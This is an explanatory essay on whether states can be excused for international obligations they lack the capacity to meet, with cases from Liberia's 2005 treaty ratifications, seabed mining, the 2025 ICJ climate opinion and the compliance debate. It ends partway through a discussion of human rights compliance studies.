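# International obligations that states lack the capacity to meet: whether they do harm, and how compliance regimes should respond

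## What does it mean for a state to lack the capacity to comply?

States take on some international duties by joining treaties, and receive others from bodies such as the UN Security Council or from technical standards that a government cannot easily refuse. Many of these duties are the same for every state, but states differ greatly in their means of carrying them out. A rich state has departments of people who draft laws, inspect factories and write reports to treaty bodies, while a state just out of a civil war may have hardly any such staff. Scholars disagree about how often states break treaties because they lack the means rather than the will, and about what other states should do in those cases.

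Liberia in 2005 is an extreme case. On the afternoon of 16 September, at a UN summit in New York, Gyude Bryant, the chairman of Liberia's post-war transitional government, endorsed 103 treaties. *Liberia submits record number of treaty actions at World Summit event* (UN News, 2005) reports that 83 of these took effect at once and the rest awaited further approvals. Ninety-nine countries took 265 treaty actions at the event (United Nations, 2005), so Liberia's 83 made up almost a third. They covered corruption, fish stocks and many other subjects.

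Liberia had about 275 registered lawyers for some 3.5 million people, according to seminar proceedings published by ZIF (2008), a German centre for peace operations. That is one lawyer for every 12,700 inhabitants, compared with one for every 400 in the United Kingdom. Liberia's solicitor general told the seminar that in January 2006 the whole prosecution service had two trained lawyers, and that six of the fifteen counties had no prosecutor. The only law school produced about 30 graduates a year. The country had no official gazette in which to publish its laws. Of 130 magistrates the International Crisis Group identified in 2006, three had trained as lawyers, according to *Contributions of Community-Based Paralegals in Delivering Access to Justice in Postwar Liberia*.

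The UN welcomed the endorsements and promised help. Ten months later it held a workshop in Monrovia where, according to its *Summary Report of the Capacity-Building Workshop on Treaty Law and Practice*, over 130 officials, legislators, police and members of civil society drew up plans for carrying out the new treaties. But Liberia's problems went beyond shortages. *Liberia obeys donors and renounces thieving*, a news report archived by Liberia Past and Present, quotes the Crisis Group on the donors' view that theft and fraud inside the transitional government were large enough to sabotage the peace. Some of Liberia's later failures may therefore have come from a lack of will.

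### Capacity and compliance

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out what it has decided or promised. It depends on trained officials, money, information, legal authority and control of territory. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, divide it into extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and enforcing the law throughout the territory) and administrative capacity (making policy, delivering services and regulating commerce). The three depend on one another. To collect a tax, for instance, a state needs records of who owes it, collectors who don't steal it and some power to enforce payment. Complying with treaties probably depends most on administrative capacity. Cole, whom Hanson and Sigman cite, argues that administrative capacity helps a state enforce human rights treaties and that the other kinds do not.

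Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule requires. Implementation means putting the rule into practice, for example by passing laws, writing regulations and setting up agencies. Effectiveness ordinarily means whether a treaty solves the problem it addresses, but *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) uses the word more narrowly, for how far a rule changes behaviour in the desired direction.

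A state can have one of these without the others. Raustiala notes that for most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. The quotas had little effect, and compliance looked nearly perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. After the Soviet collapse, the successor states complied with many environmental treaties simply because their economies had shrunk and polluted less.

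Somalia, by contrast, implemented a rule it had little prospect of enforcing. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had asked it to license imports and exports of those chemicals. Davis and Kingsbury (2010) report in *Obligation Overload* that Somalia introduced such a system while its government held only a small part of the country. The licences could hardly control trade in the rest of the country.

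Because compliance and effectiveness can differ in this way, some political scientists have wanted to stop studying compliance. Putnam (2019), in *Resurrecting Compliance*, calls that an over-correction that makes it harder to see how law affects behaviour. Compliance still matters for a state short of officials, because supervisory bodies check for it and other states may punish non-compliance.

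### Which duties take capacity, and for how long

A duty not to do something usually requires little state capacity. A government with no nuclear programme keeps a promise not to build nuclear weapons by doing nothing. Hands Off Cain's *Liberia. Acceded to Second Protocol* (2005) reports that one of the 83 treaties that bound Liberia at once was the UN protocol on abolishing the death penalty. To comply, Liberia has to change its criminal law and decide not to execute anyone, neither of which needs a large civil service.

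Duties to act require more capacity than duties to refrain, and some require far more than others. Passing a law takes drafters and a working legislature. Regulating private firms takes a register of the firms, inspectors who can reach them, and courts that will enforce a fine. Reporting seems less demanding, but it recurs, and Davis and Kingsbury note that very small and very poor states struggle just to gather the data and write the reports they owe.

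A treaty duty that is worded as a duty to refrain can require a state to act. When private ships dump waste at sea, a ban on dumping requires the state whose ports they use to register, monitor and stop them. Likewise, a government that has promised not to interfere in a neighbouring country may have to rein in army units that no longer obey it.

Incapacity also varies in how long it lasts. A rich country may recover quickly from an earthquake, and Germany and Japan recovered quickly from defeat in 1945, but Davis and Kingsbury treat these as exceptions. In their reading of the case histories, a fragile state (one that cannot perform the basic functions of government) rarely stops being fragile within 15 to 20 years.

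The two kinds of incapacity often occur together. Nepal joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2004 and promised to pass 10 new laws and amend 25 others. By the end of 2007 it had passed 3 and amended 8. Cambodia, which joined in the same year, had adopted 24 of its 47 promised reforms. According to the study that Davis and Kingsbury draw on, the causes were weak administration in both countries and also political turmoil in Nepal. A later deadline could be enough for turmoil, which may pass, but it does much less for a country that has nobody to draft the laws.

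Treaties also last for decades, and successor treaties often require more, but the leaders who accept a treaty may be looking only a year or two ahead. An elected government replaced Bryant's four months after the New York ceremony.

### Obligation overload

A state may be able to meet each of its duties on its own but not all of them together. Davis and Kingsbury call this obligation overload. They apply the term only to duties that require action and are not debts, whether those duties bind in law or only in practice. For example, the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, are not legally binding. But the FATF asks its members to discourage their banks from dealing with uncooperative jurisdictions, and few governments can withstand that.

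Suppose a ministry has 20 trained officials and its government has joined three treaties, each of which takes ten officials to carry out. The ministry has enough staff for any two of the treaties, but all three together need 30 officials, so it is ten short even though no single treaty requires anything unreasonable. In general, a state with capacity C and duties that require r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is overloaded when every r is smaller than C but their sum is larger than C.

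In the example, the body that supervises the third treaty will see a ministry that has 20 officials, twice what that treaty needs, and still hasn't met its duty. This looks like unwillingness, and in a sense it is, because the ministry chose which treaty to neglect. But it had to neglect at least one. If it instead divides its staff evenly, giving each treaty six or seven people, and each treaty really does need ten, it will fail to comply with any of them.

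The example assumes that any official can work on any treaty. Davis and Kingsbury have roughly this situation in mind. They argue that fragile states lack people trained in law or public administration, and complying with almost every treaty requires such people. They don't apply the term to narrower shortages, such as a country having too few vets to certify its cattle for export, or to the ordinary strain that most governments feel.

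States come to lack the capacity to comply in several ways. Some accept duties in good years and then lose their tax base, their civil servants, or a foreign patron who had paid for compliance or kept critics away. The benefits of a treaty may shrink at the same time. An investment treaty, for example, attracts few investors to a country that cannot keep them safe.

Other governments are already fragile when they sign, and they miscalculate by giving too little weight to future problems or by relying on a donor who offers to pay the full cost but pays only part. Sometimes the executive wants the outside pressure because it sees no other way to get a law or a budget through the legislature.

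Many duties come from outside with little consent from the state, through Security Council resolutions, World Bank loan conditions, foreign court rulings or the import rules of a large market. A government may also join many treaties at once to signal to lenders and investors that the country is open to business again. Lenders and investors seldom read the details, so the signal works about as well when nobody has worked out what compliance would require.

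Liberia's afternoon in New York looks mostly like a signal, with some miscalculation. Debt relief then brought outside conditions, mainly on how the government managed public money. Davis and Kingsbury follow the country to 2010 and find that it met those conditions but was behind on much else. In 2009 a West African body affiliated with the FATF judged that Liberia's money-laundering laws were well behind its neighbours' and urged it to put its limited resources into better laws and a financial intelligence unit. Critics complained that the anti-corruption commission lacked staff and money. Liberia applied to join the WTO in 2007, but three years later it had still not filed the memorandum that starts the negotiation.

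This suggests overload, but it is only weak evidence that the 103 treaties themselves are the cause. Only the shortfall at the anti-corruption commission is obviously linked to the ceremony, where Liberia ratified the UN Convention against Corruption. The others concern standards from elsewhere. The paper is also a preliminary draft that relies on cases and does not add up any one state's obligations. Its main remedy is a procedure, modelled on insolvency law, for adjusting duties that a state cannot meet in full, and this would work only if someone could add up those obligations.

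### Measuring capacity

The most widely used figures on state capacity come from the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators. One of its six indicators, Government Effectiveness, covers perceptions of public services, the civil service, how policy is made and carried out, and the credibility of the government's decisions. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the current method, which combines 35 surveys and expert assessments across the six indicators, covers over 200 economies and includes a new scale from 0 to 100.

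The scores have wide margins of error. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the 2024 scores differ by more than these margins for about 60 percent of pairs of countries, so about 40 percent of pairs cannot be reliably told apart. A treaty that gave lighter duties to every state below some score would have trouble justifying different treatment for states just above and just below it. Only about 14 percent of countries moved significantly in two decades, which fits the claim that fragility lasts, but a measure this coarse would also miss small improvements. The Bank warns that the scores are often too coarse to guide particular reforms, and they do not show whether a given ministry is able to license chemical imports.

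Researchers also use the bureaucracy rating in the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial guide published by the PRS Group. According to the company, its editors assign the points from a fixed set of questions, and bureaucracy counts for at most 4 of the 100 points for political risk. In the definition reproduced by the QoG Institute at the University of Gothenburg, high marks go to countries whose officials can govern without drastic changes of policy or interruptions in services. That is useful to an investor worried about an election, but a civil service could score well and still have no one who can inspect a port. The rating also doesn't provide an independent check on the World Bank's figures, because the Bank uses the PRS Group's data as one of its sources.

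Some scholars infer a state's capacity from results. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor et al.) mentions one measure that treats high vaccination rates as a sign of administrative capability. Hanson and Sigman object to measuring capacity by the state's effects on society, because a poor result may come from a decision not to act, and such a measure can't be used to distinguish inability from unwillingness. Their own index combines 21 indicators of the three parts of capacity, but according to Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023), its data stop in 2015.

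Audits by the regimes themselves come closest to assessing the duty in question. FATF-style reviews, for example, cover a country's laws on money laundering and the agency that enforces them. But each audit covers only one regime, which is the same weakness as in the example of the 20 officials. The Caribbean affiliate of the FATF recommended that Haiti add 16 people to its anti-money-laundering agency. Davis and Kingsbury report considerable doubt that more staff would have fixed the agency's weaknesses, which had other causes. Assessors in such a review don't have to ask which other office would lose those 16 people, and no body is responsible for asking this across all regimes.

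### Harm and response

Whether a duty beyond a state's means does harm is a separate question from how a regime should respond to the shortfall. If the ministry in the earlier example ignores the third treaty, it is in breach, but the country's citizens may be no worse off than if the government had never joined. If it puts all 20 officials on the first two treaties, it complies with both but has nobody left for other work, such as collecting taxes or running clinics.

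How much a duty harms a state doesn't directly determine the right response. Other countries may be unable to safely waive a duty that badly strains a weak state, because they would suffer if the state didn't meet it. Even when a duty does no damage, a sanction for missing it would achieve nothing if the state has no officials to assign to the task.

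## Does international law excuse a state that cannot comply?

Roman lawyers held that nobody can owe the impossible, and lawyers still cite the jurist Celsus's maxim, *impossibilium nulla obligatio est*. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, made the idea part of a theory of what law is. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he listed eight ways a ruler can try to make law and fail, including keeping the rules secret and demanding conduct beyond people's powers. Fuller thought that a complete failure in any of these respects leaves a country with no legal system, rather than a bad one, because law works by giving people rules they can follow.

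Fuller also considered a defence of impossible demands. A good teacher may stretch pupils by asking for more than they can do, then praise whatever they manage. Lawmakers can't easily copy this, he argued, because when people fall short, officials must either punish them for failing to do the impossible or overlook the breach and so weaken respect for the law. The bodies supervising Liberia's 103 treaties faced a similar choice. But Fuller was writing about citizens, who don't consent to each statute, whereas governments mostly consent to their treaties, so a government that signs up to something it can't do is partly to blame.

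International law accepts the maxim, but few states benefit from it. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, list the circumstances in which breaking an obligation is not wrongful. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out when a state may end or suspend a treaty.

### Force majeure and necessity

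Force majeure (Article 23) excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk of it. The Commission's examples include bad weather that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace, an earthquake, and an insurrection in which the government loses control of part of the country. The Commission excludes cases where a political or economic crisis has only made performance harder, and cases that result from the state's own neglect.

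Tribunals have been strict about when inability excuses a state from complying. After two French agents took part in sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*, France agreed to keep them on the Pacific island of Hao, but it brought them home early. France pleaded force majeure, and the arbitrators held that this defence requires "absolute and material impossibility" and does not cover obligations that have only become more burdensome.

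Necessity (Article 25) applies to a state that could perform its obligation, but only by putting an essential interest at grave risk. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect that interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation rules it out or if the state itself contributed to the situation. The plea also fails if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive one, and the Commission counts cooperation with other states among the alternatives. A government that never asked for help may therefore have trouble showing that it had no other way to protect the interest.

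Lack of money has rarely excused a state from its obligations. The Ottoman Empire blamed its late payment of a debt to Russia on extreme financial difficulty. In 1912 the arbitrators accepted that a state need not carry out a duty if doing so would be self-destructive, but they thought it was clearly an exaggeration to say that paying about 6 million francs would have endangered the empire.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, confirmed in 1997 that necessity is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty on the subject. Hungary had cited ecological dangers when it stopped work on a system of Danube dams that it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia. The Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because Hungary could have dealt with the dangers by other means and had helped to create the situation.

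A successful plea also gives a state only limited relief. Under Article 27, the state must comply again when the emergency ends, and must comply in part if the emergency eases in part. It may still have to compensate others for their material losses. The Commission reasons that a state could otherwise shift the burden of protecting its own interests onto an innocent state.

### Ending or suspending the treaty

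The Vienna Convention is stricter still. Under Article 61, a party may withdraw from a treaty if something indispensable for carrying it out has permanently disappeared, for example if the river it concerns has dried up. If the impossibility is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. Delegates at the conference that drafted the convention considered extending the article to states that could not make certain payments because of serious financial difficulties. They recognised that such difficulties could excuse a missed payment, but would not let a state end or suspend a treaty because of them.

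Under Article 62, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. A state can't use the article to escape a boundary treaty, or if its own breach caused the change. Hungary made this argument too, citing the fall of communism and the dams' declining economic value, but the Court did not think either had transformed Hungary's duties radically enough.

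### Why chronic weakness rarely qualifies

The ministry described earlier has 20 trained officials and three treaties that need ten each. Nothing has happened to it that could count as force majeure, and it could perform whichever treaty is in dispute by moving staff from another. It could plead necessity only if neglecting the treaty were the only way to avert a grave peril, which is conceivable during an epidemic but not in an ordinary year. Article 61 doesn't help because nothing has disappeared, and Article 62 doesn't help if the ministry was just as short of staff when its government signed.

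Obligation overload falls outside these doctrines because a court applies them to one obligation at a time, and the ministry's problem comes from the obligations combined.

A government that has lost territory to rebels has a stronger claim to be excused, because the Commission specifically mentions that case. Somalia's government could argue that it was materially unable to control chemical imports through ports it did not hold. Other parties might answer that a state accepts the risk by taking on a duty after it has lost the territory, although the Commission says any such acceptance must be unequivocal.

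This strictness is justified because states can abuse excuses. Germany pleaded necessity when it invaded Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the Commission calls perhaps the classic abuse of the plea. A staff shortage would be even easier to abuse as an excuse, because almost every government is short of staff somewhere and outsiders can't measure capacity well enough to tell honest claims from dishonest ones.

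### Due diligence

Capacity matters more at an earlier stage, when a court decides whether the state has broken the obligation. Some duties require a result, such as filing a report by a certain date. Others require due diligence, meaning reasonable effort, and a state that makes this effort has complied even if it fails to prevent the harm. A few treaties, such as the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, make the duty depend on a state's resources. With due diligence, though, judges usually have to decide how much to expect of a poor state.

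Tribunals have not always made allowances for a state's limited capacity. On 28 January 1987, a Sri Lankan security operation against Tamil rebels left a shrimp farm near Batticaloa in ruins and, by the investor's account, 21 of its staff dead. The investor, Asian Agricultural Products Ltd (AAPL) of Hong Kong, brought a claim under an investment treaty between Britain and Sri Lanka that promised "full protection and security". AAPL argued that Sri Lanka had to pay for the damage regardless of who had caused it. In 1990 a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, rejected that argument. It knew of no case in which judges had read such words as a guarantee, and it held that Sri Lanka owed only due diligence.

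The tribunal then had to decide how much diligence was required. In the 1920s the arbitrator Max Huber, deciding British claims against Spain over losses in Morocco, had asked what it had been possible for the authorities to do. The tribunal said the law had since moved away from considering the limited means of local authorities, and was moving towards what an investor could legitimately expect from "a reasonably well organized modern State". Sri Lanka lost, and italaw's *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. (AAPL) v. Republic of Sri Lanka* gives the damages as $460,000, plus part of the costs. One arbitrator dissented, criticising the majority in an opinion also on italaw for failing to appreciate the security situation and the national emergency.

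The award is probably weaker authority for an objective standard than its wording suggests. The majority mainly faulted the government for not first trying to get suspected rebels off the farm's staff peacefully. That would have taken some conversations with the managers, who said they had been cooperating with the authorities. Sri Lanka might therefore well have lost under Huber's test too.

The ICJ took a different approach in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), a case under the Genocide Convention. Bosnia had sued Serbia over several massacres, including the one at Srebrenica in 1995, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. The Court held that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but need not succeed. What is reasonable varies by case and depends above all on the state's capacity to influence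 the people likely to commit the crime, which is affected by factors such as its distance from the events and its political links with those people. Serbia was in breach because it had close links with the Bosnian Serb army and did nothing. The Court ordered no compensation, because nobody had shown that Serbian efforts would have stopped the massacre.

Capacity here mostly means influence over other people rather than trained officials, so a poor state next door may have more of it than a rich one far away. The Court also held that a state can't defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded. Low capacity therefore reduces how much a state has to do without removing its duty to try.

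The two decisions concern different treaties, and neither overrules the other. Still, courts will reach different results depending on whether they ask what a well-organised state would have done or what the state before them could have done, and a weak state will usually prefer the second test.

### The seabed opinion

Deep seabed mining raised this problem directly. A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it, and in 2008 Nauru and Tonga each put forward a company. The American Society of International Law puts Nauru's population at less than 10,000 and its GDP at $34 million. Nauru had assumed that it could limit its liability. In 2010 it argued that developing countries would effectively be unable to take part if they couldn't do so, and it asked the International Seabed Authority, which regulates the mining, to seek a legal opinion.

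The result was *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), a unanimous opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Law of the Sea Convention makes a sponsoring state responsible for ensuring that its contractor follows the rules. The Chamber held that this is a duty of due diligence. The state must pass laws, take administrative measures and enforce them with some vigilance, but it isn't liable for every violation by the contractor. The effort required changes as science advances and is greater for riskier activities. Exploiting minerals, for instance, calls for more care than prospecting for them.

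The Chamber held that the general rules on the responsibilities and liability of sponsoring states apply equally to developing and developed states. The convention does favour developing states in several ways, for example by reserving mining areas for them and by promising training and technology. But it gives such preferences only where a specific provision grants them, and the Chamber found none in the general rules.

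The Chamber also reasoned that if poor states owed less, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in them, take their nationality and obtain their sponsorship to escape stricter controls. It feared the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience", much like the flags of convenience that shipowners use. Lighter duties would then attract risky activity to the states least able to supervise it.

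The Chamber left some room for capacity in the direct obligations that sponsoring states also owe, such as assisting the Authority and applying a precautionary approach, which means acting on plausible signs of serious danger before the science is certain. It said that the rules on these obligations could treat developing states differently, and the mining regulations already did so for precaution. They refer to a principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration under which states apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so the requirements may be stricter for developed states. The Chamber considered the division into developed and developing states too crude for this purpose and looked instead to the scientific knowledge and technical capability that a given state has in the relevant field. The Chamber made no such allowance for the duty to apply best environmental practices.

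Poisel, in *Deep Seabed Mining*, reads the opinion as setting the highest standards of due diligence for every sponsoring state, whatever its finances. This reading is right about the general duty but incomplete, because the Chamber also called precaution an integral part of due diligence. If precaution varies with capability, then due diligence would seem to vary with capability too, at least a little. The Chamber didn't explain how this fits with equal treatment.

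### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but judges and governments take them seriously. ASIL notes that this was only the fifth unanimous one in the Court's history.

The Court held that customary law requires every state to exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. The standard is stringent because the danger is so serious and well established. But the duty is to use "all the means at its disposal", and the Court inferred from these words that a state's capabilities are a key factor in how much it must do. It quoted the International Law Commission's view that one expects a different degree of care from a state with a developed economy and highly evolved institutions than from states "which are not so well placed".

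The climate opinion makes its largest allowance for incapacity when discussing scientific information. If a state lacks the capacity to obtain such information and act on it properly, including because it lacks resources, its failure to take preventive measures "may not constitute a lack of due diligence". There may then be no breach to excuse. This is much more generous than force majeure, which a shortage of resources hardly ever satisfies, although the Court wrote "may" and gave no example.

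It also set limits. The standard for each state can't depend only on whether it is labelled "developed" or "developing", because national circumstances matter too. The standard rises as a state grows richer and more capable. Limited means can't justify undue delay or a general exemption, so even a poorly resourced state must do what it can.

Not every climate duty is flexible in this way. Under the Paris Agreement, each party must prepare a national climate plan and submit a new one every five years. The Court classed this as an obligation of result, said that failing to meet it would be a breach, and made no allowance for capacity. It did allow for capacity in judging how ambitious a plan is and how hard a state has tried to carry it out. This is somewhat odd for a state with very few officials, which may be excused for cutting emissions slowly but not for failing to submit a plan. Davis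 and Kingsbury found that very small and very poor states struggled with this kind of task.

### What happens to the victims

A standard that varies with a state's capacity is fairer to weak states, but it may be less fair to the people harmed. Suppose two countries each have a factory upstream of a different group of farmers in a third country. One government employs hundreds of inspectors and the other employs one. Both factories leak solvent into the water for a year before anyone notices. The government with hundreds of inspectors has probably failed in its duty, but the other may not have. If it has not, the farmers downstream of its factory have no claim against it, even though they drink the same solvent.

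These farmers could even be worse off than if the weak state had broken a stricter duty and then pleaded necessity. A state whose breach is excused may still owe compensation, but a state that has exercised due diligence hasn't committed a breach and ordinarily owes nothing.

One reply is that a state's limited capacity lowers the standard only to a point. In its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, the International Law Commission said any government should show a minimum of vigilance over dangerous activities on its territory, and the ICJ has now ruled out a general exemption. This helps, but nobody has said how much vigilance the minimum requires of a government with, for example, only one inspector.

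A stricter standard might also give the farmers little in practice. A judgment doesn't provide a state with inspectors, and a large award against a country with Nauru's GDP would probably go unpaid. This argument is strongest when the state is very poor and the loss is very large. But many states that lack inspectors could still pay a sum like the $460,000 awarded against Sri Lanka.

Compensation could come from someone other than the state. In the seabed regime, the contractor is liable for damage from its own wrongful acts, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for damage that neither the contractor nor the state has to pay for. If someone pays into it, such a fund protects victims without treating a weak state as careless.

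The most persuasive reply, where it applies, is that a state that can't supervise a dangerous activity can often refuse to host it. Refusing a licence takes far less capacity than inspecting a plant for 30 years. Both the Chamber and the ICJ hold that greater danger requires greater care, but neither explains what to require when the danger is high and the state's capability is low. It seems reasonable to hold a state to the full standard if it invited the danger, but the case for leniency is much stronger if the danger comes from rebels or from the ordinary emissions of a poor population. This distinction would explain why the Chamber insisted on equal duties for states that choose to sponsor mining, while the ICJ made more allowance for emissions, which every state produces.

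Poor countries can object that if they refuse every hazardous industry, they also give up the income they need to pay for inspectors. Nauru made a similar argument in 2010. The Chamber responded that developing states should receive the assistance they need, including training, to take part in seabed mining on an equal footing.

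## Do states break treaties because they cannot comply or because they will not?

Training and money help a government that wants to comply and lacks the means, but they do little when a government never meant to comply. Since the early 1990s, scholars have disagreed about which kind of government accounts for most breaches. Supporters of the management approach blame unclear rules, low capacity and the time it takes to make changes, and they recommend dialogue and assistance. Supporters of the enforcement approach think a demanding agreement lasts only if states that break it face penalties.

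### Breach without bad faith

In *On Compliance*, the best-known statement of the management approach, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states tend to keep their treaties and seldom violate them on purpose. They called this an assumption rather than a finding, because they saw no way to measure how often states comply. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it isn't obvious how to rate its compliance. They thought the rival assumption, that states keep promises only when it benefits them, was equally impossible to prove.

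They had several reasons for preferring their own assumption. Officials are short of time, so they usually follow an existing rule instead of reassessing whether it serves their state's interests. Governments spend years negotiating treaties and can often keep out terms that don't suit them. Officials also feel some obligation to obey the law, and they would hardly argue so long over a treaty's wording if they thought it wasn't binding.

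Chayes and Chayes traced many apparent breaches to ambiguous language. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only on the periphery of their territory. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which may or may not have counted as the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and eventually admitted that this radar broke the treaty.

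Other breaches came from limited capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. A group of experts found that the great majority of the rest were developing countries, most of which could not report without technical help. Rich countries had gaps in capacity too. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where export controls were presumably among the strictest.

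The third cause was time. A treaty that requires large social or economic changes can't produce them at once, so an observer who checks after two years may mistake a government's normal progress for a breach.

Of these causes, only limited capacity is strictly an inability to comply. A government that interprets a vague clause in its own favour could usually have interpreted it the other way. Chayes and Chayes claimed that few breaches are calculated, which is weaker than claiming that most are involuntary. They also thought a regime could tolerate some breaches, much as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit.

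Their evidence consists mostly of examples. They also cite a survey of 200 years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only 40 theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment became inconvenient and compliance was seriously in doubt. But the survey covers only one powerful state, which could often avoid making inconvenient commitments.

### Shallow treaties

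Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised a similar objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted that states mostly comply and that punishment is rare, but thought this might only show that most treaties require little.

"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" compares treaties to school concerts. A school board member attends 15 concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals and 15 in a district that hasn't. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break. High compliance may therefore show that treaties require little, rather than that enforcement is unnecessary.

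Comparing treaties fairly therefore requires knowing how difficult each one is. Downs and colleagues call this depth, and measure it by how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this standard, many successful treaties look shallow. The second US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Economists they cite concluded that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

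Where treaties became deeper, enforcement often became stronger. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The WTO required more of its members and removed the veto. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement.

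Oil tankers are a more ambiguous case. Until 1978, tankers discharged three to thirty times as much oil at sea as a treaty allowed. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain any tanker without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the threat of detention, which surely mattered. But an inspector can also see a ballast tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, so the new rule required less capacity to enforce.

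The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War are counterexamples, because they were deep and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues mostly discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing, and it is hard to say what the Soviets would have built without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it sets aside some of the best evidence against their argument.

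The two sides also looked at different states. Chayes and Chayes took their examples of incapacity largely from developing countries and the former Soviet Union. The governments that Downs and colleagues accuse of cheating, such as the United States, Japan and the members of the European Community, had plenty of officials. A lack of staff doesn't explain why Japan, between the world wars, built a cruiser 20 percent larger than it had announced under a naval treaty.

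The comparison with orchestras also works less well for weak states, because it assumes that governments know which obligations they can meet. Liberia's transitional government endorsed 103 treaties in an afternoon, apparently without checking whether it could carry them out. Because careful governments avoid treaties they can't carry out, their high compliance may be poor evidence about incapacity, and breaches by careless governments are more informative.

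### How much temptation a treaty can bear

Downs and colleagues use a mathematical model of two countries that each gain from cheating on a tariff agreement. The same logic can be written more simply. A state complies if

G ≤ L × d/(1 − d)

Here G is the one-off gain from breaking the treaty, and L is what the state loses in each later period because others punish it. The weight d, between 0 and 1, is how much the state cares about the next period compared with this one. If punishment starts in the next period and never ends, the state values its losses at dL + d²L + d³L + ..., which equals L × d/(1 − d).

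Suppose d is 0.8 and L is 5. Then d/(1 − d) is 4, and the treaty can hold as long as G is no more than 20. A deeper treaty makes each state give up more, so each gains more by cheating. If G rises to 30, the treaty holds only if L is at least 7.5.

Punishment that ends early deters much less. If the other states stop punishing after two periods, the violator loses 4 and then 3.2, so the threat deters only violations that would gain it no more than 7.2. In the tariff model, where each country would otherwise charge 100 percent, two periods of retaliation are enough to support a 5 percent cut. Even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

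Short-sighted leaders are also harder to deter. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the same permanent punishment deters a temptation of only 5 instead of 20. A transitional government that expects to leave office in four months may have a very low d, so it may break a treaty even if it has enough officials to comply.

### When a state cannot afford to comply

The inequality describes a state that could comply if it chose. For a state that lacks capacity, two more quantities matter: K, the cost of acquiring the capacity, and B, the most that the government could spend on it. By breaking the treaty the state saves K, so K is part of its gain from breach. If that is the whole gain, the state complies only if both of these are true:

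- K ≤ L × d/(1 − d), so that complying is worth the cost.
- K ≤ B, so that the state can pay it.

Suppose K is 12 and B is 8, with d and L as before. The threatened punishment is worth 20, so the government would rather pay 12 and comply, but it has only 8. If other states double L to 10, the punishment is worth 40, but the government still has only 8. If they punish it by restricting its trade, lower revenue may leave it with even less. A grant of 4 that it spends on the treaty would let it comply.

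Now suppose the government has 30 to spend and K is 25. It can afford to comply but would rather accept a punishment worth 20. Raising L to 6.25 would be just enough to change its mind. Some states are both unable and unwilling to comply. If K is 25 and B is 8, a heavier punishment would make the government want to comply, but it still could not afford to.

These conditions treat capacity as something money can buy at once. But a country whose only law school produces 30 graduates a year can't quickly hire 100 prosecutors, whatever its budget. More punishment or more money may do little until it has trained more lawyers.

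### Tests on human rights treaties

If incapacity causes many breaches, states with stronger bureaucracies should comply more, other things being equal. Cole tested this in 2015 on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, using two-stage regression, which can help account for states choosing whether to join. States with more effective bureaucracies complied better, both on civil and political rights and on physical integrity rights, such as freedom from torture.

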